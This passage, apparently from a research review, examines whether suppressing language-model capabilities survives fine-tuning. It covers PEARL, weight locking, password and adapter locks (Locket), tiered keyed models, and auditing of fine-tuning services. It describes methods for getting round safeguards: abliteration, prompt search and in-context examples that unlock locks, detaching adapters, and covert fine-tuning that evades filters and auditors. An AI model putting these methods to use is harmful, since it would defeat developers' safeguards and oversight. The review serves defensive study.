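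| Behaviour and retraining data | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, before retraining | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Cheating, 500 bad examples | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Cheating, 2,000 bad examples | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| Cheating, 6,000 harmless examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Broad misalignment, before retraining | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Broad misalignment, 2,000 bad examples | 7.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
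| Broad misalignment, 18,000 bad examples | 14.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

PEARL slowed the return of cheating but did not prevent it, although 21.8 per cent is still below the original model's rate. It worked much better against the broad behaviour. Training the original model, which had never been misaligned in this way, on the same 18,000 examples raised its rate of broad behaviour to 26.5 per cent, so PEARL left the model harder to corrupt than the original. Training on harmless data did not revive the broad behaviour under any of the three methods, and after ordinary fine-tuning it lowered the rate from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

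The team used the same language model to reward PEARL's answers during training and to grade the final answers, which could have favoured PEARL. Its misalignment rate was still 1.4 per cent or less throughout with three other graders. On 48 questions not used in training, PEARL's rate after 18,000 bad examples was 2.0 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

Part of PEARL's lead over GRPO comes from sampling more answers. When both methods sampled 24 answers per prompt, misalignment after 18,000 bad examples was 1.5 per cent with GRPO and 0.1 per cent with PEARL, so the bad openings also helped. Suppression was much less durable when the model was trained on bad openings followed by written corrections, without reinforcement learning. Cheating then reached 35.4 per cent and broad misalignment 12.5 per cent.

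Results also differed between models. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate after 500 bad examples was about 7.5 per cent with both PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning, but after 2,000 it was lower with ordinary fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning benefited from examples aimed directly at the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B was trained on the same kind of examples and showed the opposite result.

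These experiments concern unwanted behaviour rather than a withheld skill. The cheating model could already answer many of the questions, and PEARL rewarded it for answering them. Withholding a skill instead requires training the model against giving good answers, so PEARL's success is only indirect evidence that a password lock or unlearning could be made to last.

### Making all fine-tuning slower

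A developer could instead make fine-tuning harder for any purpose. Rosati and colleagues slowed learning by rescaling weights without changing a model's answers. However, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an attacker can compare the sizes of the weights, spot the imbalance that rescaling creates and reverse it.

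Their May 2026 paper, from Apple, measures a lock by cost. Let C(f → p) be the GPU-hours needed to bring the original model f to performance p on some task by the cheapest available route, including the search for good settings. A locked model g has a locking factor of κ if

C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

for every task and target, while g performs almost as well as f before fine-tuning. This turns the two-level problem around, because it fixes the result the attacker wants and asks what that result costs. No lock can stop an attacker who can afford to train an equivalent model from scratch.

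The method exploits a difference between using a model and training it. To answer a prompt, a computer can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. To calculate gradients, it has to keep them or compute them again. Sakamoto and colleagues replace each feed-forward block, a standard part of every layer, with a long chain of thin layers:

h(next) = h + αU σ(V · norm(h)).

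V compresses the *d* numbers in h to *r* numbers, where *r* is much smaller, σ is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to *d*. The factor α is learned, and norm rescales h. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, *d* is 1,024 and *r* is 32, so 141 thin layers have about as many parameters as the block they replace. But training has to keep full-width activations for each thin layer, so the memory needed for these blocks grows roughly in proportion to d/r, here 32. Freezing the new layers doesn't avoid this, because gradients still pass through them.

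To keep the model's behaviour, the developer trains each chain to reproduce the output of the old block, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. Locking still lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 73.0 to 58.1. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the larger loss partly to using the same amount of matching data for both sizes. They also didn't have Qwen's original training data, and the losses were smaller in models they had trained themselves.

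They measured resistance on those models, at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each range below covers the three sizes.

| Fine-tuning data | Remaining loss gap | Token ratio | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | 0.022–0.045 | 1.5–5.2 | 17–47 |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 0.046–0.053 | 1.9–3.2 | 17–39 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.061–0.105 | 1.6–1.8 | 28–48 |
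| Source code | No clear gap | 1.5–1.6 | 26–40 |
| Sentiment of short reviews | Both reached 90% accuracy | About 1 | 15–29 |

The token ratio compares the amount of data used to train the locked model with the amount the unlocked model needed to reach the same loss or accuracy. The time ratio compares training times in the same way, except on Alpaca and BeaverTails, where it compares how long each model took to reach its own best loss. The times come from unoptimised code that also makes the locked model slow in ordinary use, so an attacker with better software might face a smaller slowdown.

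The loss gaps are small. A gap of 0.045 means the locked model gives the correct next token about 4 per cent less probability on average, since e^(−0.045) is 0.956. The researchers did not score the answers of the models trained on BeaverTails for harm, and a slightly higher loss on unsafe text doesn't show that such a model would refuse more often or give less useful harmful answers.

The sentiment result may be the closest to reactivation. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the original model can already largely tell positive reviews from negative ones, so fine-tuning only has to connect that ability to the output. The locked model learned the task in about as many steps as the unlocked one, but each step took longer. That slowdown may not matter when an attack needs few steps. *Badllama 3* reported removing an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals in one minute, and a seventeenfold slowdown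 would raise that to 17 minutes. Weight locking is probably a greater obstacle to teaching a new skill, which takes far more training.

Locked models learned at almost the same rate per token with chains of anywhere from 1 to 142 layers, so depth may matter less than the design suggests. Replacing the original blocks seems enough to produce the loss gap, while long chains mainly add time and memory use.

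An attacker could also train ordinary blocks to imitate the chains and then fine-tune the restored model. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as many resources as locking the model. But one attacker could do it once and share the unlocked weights with everyone else. The lock also increases the resources needed to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

### How the attacker's budget and settings change the result

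The same defence can look strong or weak depending on the test. The examples below use different measures, so only the two results in each row are comparable.

| Defence and model | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | Harmfulness 0.07 after at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data | At least 0.82 after full-strength fine-tuning |
| PATCHER, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.0% harmful answers with Muon | 44.9% with RMSProp |
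| PEARL, GPT-OSS-20B | 5.8% cheating after 500 bad examples | 21.8% after 2,000 |
| SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B | 4% harmful answers with one random version of abliteration | 73% when any of 96 versions may succeed |

The first row comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tuned Booster, one of their seven defences, against the weaker attack. Booster worked well against that attack, which produced a harmfulness score of 0.56 without it. It failed when the attacker used more harmful data and searched again for good settings.

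Searching over attack settings matters because a defence can block the settings its designers tried and leave others open. Once a developer releases the weights, an attacker can study them, run dozens of trials and keep the best result. Any estimate of the resources an attack needs should include those trials. Kuo and colleagues found that the search can require few resources. They used separate test requests to choose a single version of abliteration, which then succeeded against SEAM 58 per cent of the time on BeaverTails.

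A fair claim of durability therefore has to specify the attacks in 𝒜, including the type and amount of training data, the number of steps, the learning rates, optimisers and losses, and the number of trials. It should also specify whether the attacker could train all the weights or only an adapter, and whether the tests included methods without training. If the claim is about how much compute an attack needs, it should include the GPU-hours for the whole search and specify whether one attacker could unlock the model for others.

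To show that suppression survives fine-tuning, a paper also needs to report scores for the defended and undefended models before and after the attack, along with measures of their ordinary ability. Where scoring answers requires judgement, it should use more than one grader. As with unlearning, it is also useful to compare against a model that never had the behaviour or knowledge.

PEARL's strongest result by this standard is that GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 2 per cent misalignment after fine-tuning on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. PEARL also remained the most durable method at one lower and one higher learning rate. The result does not cover an attacker who trains the model on openly harmful answers.

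## Why query access rules out fine-tuning, and when that protection fails

Defences such as TAR and PATCHER try to protect a model that an attacker can retrain at will. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers only send queries. Customers then cannot fine-tune the model, however weak its lock is, but this protection lasts only as long as they have no other kind of access.

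### A search over prompts

The argument has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning replaces a model's weights θ with new weights θ′.
2. To answer a query x, the server reads θ and computes p(y | x; θ), the probability of each possible answer y. It writes nothing back to θ.
3. A customer with query access chooses x, and perhaps a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer.
4. So no query, and no number of queries, turns θ into θ′.

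Someone with the weights can search over both prompts x and fine-tuned weights θ′, but a customer with query access can search only over prompts. That search is also harder without the weights, because they are needed to compute the gradients used to find which change to a prompt would help most. The customer has to try prompts one after another, or develop them on a different model and hope they transfer.

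A provider might later train a new version of the model on its customers' conversations. That would change the weights, but the provider would choose the data and the objective.

Restricting users to queries prevents them from fine-tuning the model, but a prompt may still produce the same answers that training would. For a password-locked model, at least one such prompt exists, the one containing the password. If the password is eight random lower-case letters and the model accepts nothing else, there are about 209 billion candidates. But Tan and colleagues' results imply that their locks would also open for other strings of the same general form, in which case a few guesses could be enough.

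Prompting usually recovers less of a suppressed capability than training does, as it did with Che and colleagues' unlearned models and in the blinded audit. Withholding the weights therefore denies both attackers and outside evaluators their most reliable method.

### Why examples in a prompt are not training

A customer can put worked examples in a prompt, and these can be word for word the same as the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. With k examples in the prompt, the answer to a new question x comes from

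p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x; θ),

whereas a model fine-tuned on those examples answers from p(y | x; θ′). In the prompt, the examples are part of the input. The model computes activations for them, and its attention mechanism draws on those activations while it writes the answer. This can change the model's behaviour for a whole conversation, because the earlier text remains part of the input at every turn. A new conversation without the examples starts from the same θ as before. Some chat services save notes about a customer and add them to later prompts, but this too changes only the input.

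The difference affects ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists shorter prompts among the advantages of fine-tuning and states that customers can train on sensitive data without including it in every request.

Examples in a prompt can still get past some locks. Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics model kept scoring badly with up to ten solved problems in the prompt. But in *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) used examples to get past a password lock that makes the model refuse instead of answering badly. When they put up to eight easy solved problems before each mathematics question, the locked model replied without refusing 57 per cent of the time. It did so for 92 per cent of requests to write SQL, a language for querying databases. Greenblatt and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas *LOCKET* counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "unable", so its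 percentages may overstate how fully the examples unlocked the model.

### Locks for paying customers

He, Duddu and Asokan were studying locks as a way to sell access. Several groups had already adapted password locks to control who may use a model. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse every instruction that came without a key. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) locks only certain areas of knowledge and gives qualified users a key. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a model to respond only to queries that begin with a wake word. It is meant to protect customers who fine-tune a hosted model if someone steals the key to their account, since the model refuses a thief who doesn't know the wake word.

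He, Duddu and Asokan object to locking features with a password because customers can share it, outsiders can guess it, and someone with the weights may be able to extract it. A provider would also have to retrain the model for each new feature. Their system, Locket, has no password. It is designed for a company that sells features such as mathematics or SQL separately and already knows which customer is logged in.

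The provider trains one adapter for each feature, solely to make the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server merges the adapters for the features the customer hasn't paid for and attaches the result to an unmodified base model. Eight features need eight adapters, whereas training a separate model for every combination of locked features would require 255 models.

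An unrelated system from October 2026 is also called LOCKET. It uses keys in the prompt to choose which adapter answers, so that users without a valid key don't receive personal data from the training set (*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, 2026).

### Training an adapter to refuse

Each Locket adapter learns from two kinds of data. Ordinary conversations show it what to leave alone, and questions about the locked feature show it what to refuse. Every locked question x comes with a fixed refusal c and a useful answer r. Training minimises

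KL(π_θ ‖ π_base) on ordinary conversations + average of [−ln π_θ(c | x, δ) − ln(1 − π_θ(r | x, δ))] on locked questions.

The first term penalises any difference between the adapted model's answers and the base model's. The second rewards the refusal and penalises the useful answer.

Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance, δ, to the model's activations. Before each update, it searches for the δ, up to a maximum size, that does most to make the model give the useful answer instead of refusing. It then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses despite δ. This prepares the adapter for prompts that push the activations in similar directions. Each search takes 16 steps, and the whole training run takes only 100 updates with two examples each.

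Adding several of these adapters together caused a new problem. Each one pushes the model towards refusing, and together they pushed so hard that the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Locket therefore limits the strength of the merged adapter at each layer. It measures strength by the spectral norm ‖ΔW‖, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input, and sets the cap at

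τ × (largest spectral norm of any single adapter at that layer),

where τ is at most 1. If the merged adapter exceeds the cap, Locket scales it down to fit. Suppose three adapters have norms of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 at some layer, their sum has a norm of 4.0, and τ is 0.8. The cap is 1.6, so Locket multiplies the merged adapter by 0.4.

The capping was necessary in these tests. Seven of eight standard merging methods made the model refuse almost everything, including the feature the customer was entitled to. The eighth kept that feature working but left the locked ones largely usable.

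### How well the locks held

He, Duddu and Asokan tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows percentage scores for DeepSeek-7B-Math. The SQL and summary scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Test | No lock | Mathematics locked | Mathematics and SQL locked | Mathematics, SQL and summaries locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
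| SQL | 93 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries | 23 | 23 | 24 | 0 |
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 53 | 53 |

Locked features scored 0 in every combination of up to four, which the team reports as a 100 per cent refusal rate. The team also reports a loss of less than 7 per cent on the other features. In the worst case, locking SQL and MMLU lowered the mathematics score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28 to 21, which is seven percentage points but a quarter of the original score. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so an adapter that refuses MMLU also affects mathematics.

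The locks became less selective as the number of locked features grew. With six features locked, the three MMLU subjects among them scored between 8 and 12 per cent. With seven locked, the score on philosophy, the one subject left unlocked, fell from 49 to 34 per cent. The team chose τ separately for each combination using 100 examples from each test set, so the results are slightly optimistic.

For comparison, He, Duddu and Asokan built password locks that make a model refuse. One result shows that even a provider's own training can reopen a lock. DeepSeek-7B-Math scored 0 on mathematics when only mathematics was locked, but 35 once they had locked SQL as well. The original model scored 40. The researchers think that training the model to refuse one feature probably overwrote what it had learned about another. Llama's mathematics lock held, but the password training cut its SQL score from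 88 to 1.

The team then attacked both kinds of lock with solved examples and three automated prompt-search methods. Each range below gives the lowest and highest percentages of replies without a refusal across the four attacks.

| Model and locked feature | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Math, mathematics | 57–95 | 0–5 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math, SQL | 82–97 | 0–5 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math, MMLU | 12–89 | 2–4 |
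| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 28–93 | 0–5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQL | 26–69 | 0–3 |

Locket did far better, though the comparison somewhat favors it. The password locks had no adversarial training, and they adapt a method that Greenblatt and colleagues never meant to withstand clever prompts. The Locket team (He, Duddu and Asokan) also attacked models with only a single locked feature, reasoning that a prompt that defeats one lock will still work when other features are locked too. But when a customer has paid for no features, Locket merges several adapters and then weakens them to fit under the cap, and the team did not attack that arrangement. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed in future.

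### What "not possible" means

The LOCKET paper discusses fine-tuning in two sentences. It notes that earlier work reactivated locked features by fine-tuning with white-box access, then adds, "In our black-box setting, this is not possible."

The claim that black-box access rules out fine-tuning is correct if customers can only query the model. But it would be just as true of a lock that a single training step could remove, so it is not evidence that the lock is strong. The researchers did not fine-tune a Locket model to test whether its refusals survived.

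The paper cites Greenblatt and colleagues and Tang and colleagues for the white-box half of the claim. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments support it directly. Tang and colleagues use a different type of lock, which makes the model refuse every request instead of imitating a weaker model. Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusals, so it could plausibly undo this lock too, but the evidence that fine-tuning restores a skill comes mainly from Greenblatt and colleagues.

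Locket's threat model assumes that the strongest attacker has a local copy of the locked model but uses it only to develop prompts, which are then sent to the provider's server. This is a reasonable way to test prompts under harsh conditions, but an attacker with a local copy wouldn't need prompts. If the adapter came as a separate file, the attacker could detach it, which took the researchers 0.02 seconds. If the provider had already added the adapter to the weights, the attacker could subtract the published base model, if there is one, or fine-tune the copy.

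Adversarial training might slow the fine-tuning, but Locket's version trains the model to withstand perturbed activations, not changed weights. Similar training did little to protect one of Che and colleagues' unlearned models from tampering.

The table shows what different kinds of access would give an outsider. The entries follow from the two designs rather than from tests of each case.

| What the outsider obtains | Password lock | Locket |
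|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can search for a prompt that works, and the password is one | Can search for a prompt, but no password exists |
| The password, or a paying customer's login | Full use of the feature | Full use until the provider closes the account |
| A fine-tuning interface | Training may open the lock | Depends on how the provider combines the training with the adapters |
| The weights | Training usually opens the lock | The base model has no lock |

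### Published, leaked and stolen weights

This protection fails completely once someone outside the company has the weights, whether the developer published them, an employee leaked them or an intruder copied them. The new holder can train the model, edit its activations as Le and colleagues did, and repeat failed attempts without anyone noticing. The provider can't revoke this access the way it can block an abusive account.

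Locket offers less protection than a password lock if the weights are stolen. A password lock is part of the weights, so a thief still has to unlock the model. Locket leaves the base model intact and adds refusals on the server, so a thief who takes only the base model gets every feature immediately. That design suits a company mainly worried about unpaid use by its own customers, but it is suitable for restricting a dangerous capability only if the company can also protect the weights.

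El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, looked for a lock that would still work after the weights were published. They note that fine-tuning defeats locks that rely on a key in the prompt, and that locks based on adapters require the developer to withhold some of the weights or distribute them separately. In their *tiered language models*, the key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges an attention head with one in another layer, or a neuron with one elsewhere in the network. The swaps move about 5 per cent of the weights without changing their values. Anyone can download the model and use it in its public arrangement, and applying the key produces a second arrangement with extra abilities.

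Rearranging a finished model in this way would ruin it, so the team trains both arrangements together from the start. The team updates the movable weights only through the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other 95 per cent of the weights. The developer then trains the movable weights on private data, again through the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's predictions. Pretraining takes about 5 per cent more computation if the keyed arrangement is used in every twentieth step.

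In a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement learned to follow instructions and won more than 85 per cent of comparisons on a standard test, while the public arrangement won about 15 per cent. A 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 invented biographies, recalling all of them with the key and none without it.

The team then fine-tuned the public arrangement of the smaller model on half of the biographies and tested it on the others. It recalled none of the held-out biographies, even after 100 passes through the data. A model with no earlier training on any biographies gave the same result, so the hidden knowledge gave the attacker no visible advantage. Recall also stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90 per cent of the swaps in the key.

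El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, which a few demonstrations can unlock. But Greenblatt and colleagues recovered skills from those models, whereas this test used biographies, which are independent facts. Deeb and Roger had warned that training on some facts may not expose others stored separately. El Feghali and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could bring out a hidden skill, such as instruction-following, faster than it could teach that skill to an ordinary model. Either way, an attacker could teach the public model to follow instructions from scratch, because the team trained the keyed model on a public dataset.

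A simple test based on the weights' size could also partly identify which ones are movable, though not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues did not try more elaborate searches for the key, offered no cryptographic proof, and worked with models far smaller than those in commercial use. Their method is a promising answer to the problem of publication, but it has not been tested against the attacks that broke other locks.

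### Fine-tuning as a service

A provider can also give up this protection without releasing any weights, by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that by January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such a service or had announced one. The policy brief calls these features "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in the models they modify.

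To the customer, the service looks much like ordinary query access. The customer uploads a file, waits, and then queries a new version of the model. During the wait, the provider performs the weight update that step 4 of the argument excludes. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* states that the company uses the uploaded examples to update the model's weights. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, the same number that Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed in 2023 to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

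OpenAI is now closing this fine-tuning service, but it will keep running customers' existing fine-tuned models until it retires their base models. The models it lists for supervised fine-tuning are GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions.

A provider that offers fine-tuning has more control than one that publishes weights, because it can inspect the data, limit the training, test the trained model and refuse to run it. Microsoft scans the data for harmful content before training, cancels the job if it finds any above a set severity level, and tests the trained model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.

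These checks catch openly harmful data and models that misbehave under ordinary questioning, but they are much weaker against a customer who is trying to hide something. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight known attacks that all got past content filters because no single training example looked harmful. Some of the resulting models also passed safety tests because they misbehaved only under conditions that the attacker knew.

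The researchers built an automated auditor from the language model Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and adapt its tests to what it found. They ran it 20 times on each of the eight malicious models and on five benign ones. The table shows how often it flagged the malicious models at different false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
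|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions to both models and adapted tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The paper's headline result, the 56.2 per cent detection rate in the last row, depends on only 100 benign audits. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate therefore means a single false alarm, and detection drops to 6.2 per cent if none are allowed. The row above has a lower peak but is much steadier.

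Even at the headline rate, a large provider would have many flagged jobs to check. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and ten are malicious. The auditor would flag about six of those ten, along with about 100 honest ones. Some of the honest jobs would merit review, because harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, but the provider couldn't cancel every flagged job.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) attaches an adapter that makes a model describe what it learned in training. The researchers tested this on nine models with covert harmful training. A correct description appeared among the five most likely candidates in 57.8 per cent of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's own training included no examples of this kind, which suggests that it could also help with attacks that nobody has anticipated.

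All of these methods screen for harmful content, but a suppressed capability need not be harmful. If a company sold mathematics as a locked feature and also offered fine-tuning, a customer could try to unlock it by uploading ordinary worked solutions, which a filter for violence or hate would not flag. The same training could also unlock hazardous knowledge, since unlocking one subject often unlocked others in Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

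Unlike the blinded auditors, the provider knows what it has locked. It can measure the locked skill before and after each job and reject any model whose score has risen. It could also reapply the lock after training, as the *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* results suggest for unlearning. With Locket, it could train the customer's adapter on the base model and add the refusal adapters afterwards. Nobody has shown that the refusals would then hold, and the customer's adapter might counteract them. If the refusal adapters were already in place during training, the customer's data could directly teach the model to work around them.

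### Training a different model on the answers

Customers with query access can also train their own model on the answers they receive. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40 per cent of the capability gap between that open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

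This does not unlock the safeguarded model, whose weights stay the same and which still refuses the same requests. The ability appears in the open model, whose weights the attacker already had. Training closed 40 per cent of the gap between the open model's original score and the score of a stronger model without safeguards. That figure is not the recovered fraction for a locked model. It can't show how much of a hidden ability came back, because the open model may have learned some of what it gained from the answers.

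The finding does show a limit to what a provider can achieve by keeping its weights private. Customers with only query access cannot fine-tune the provider's model, but they can use its answers to make another model more capable, and the provider has no control over that model.
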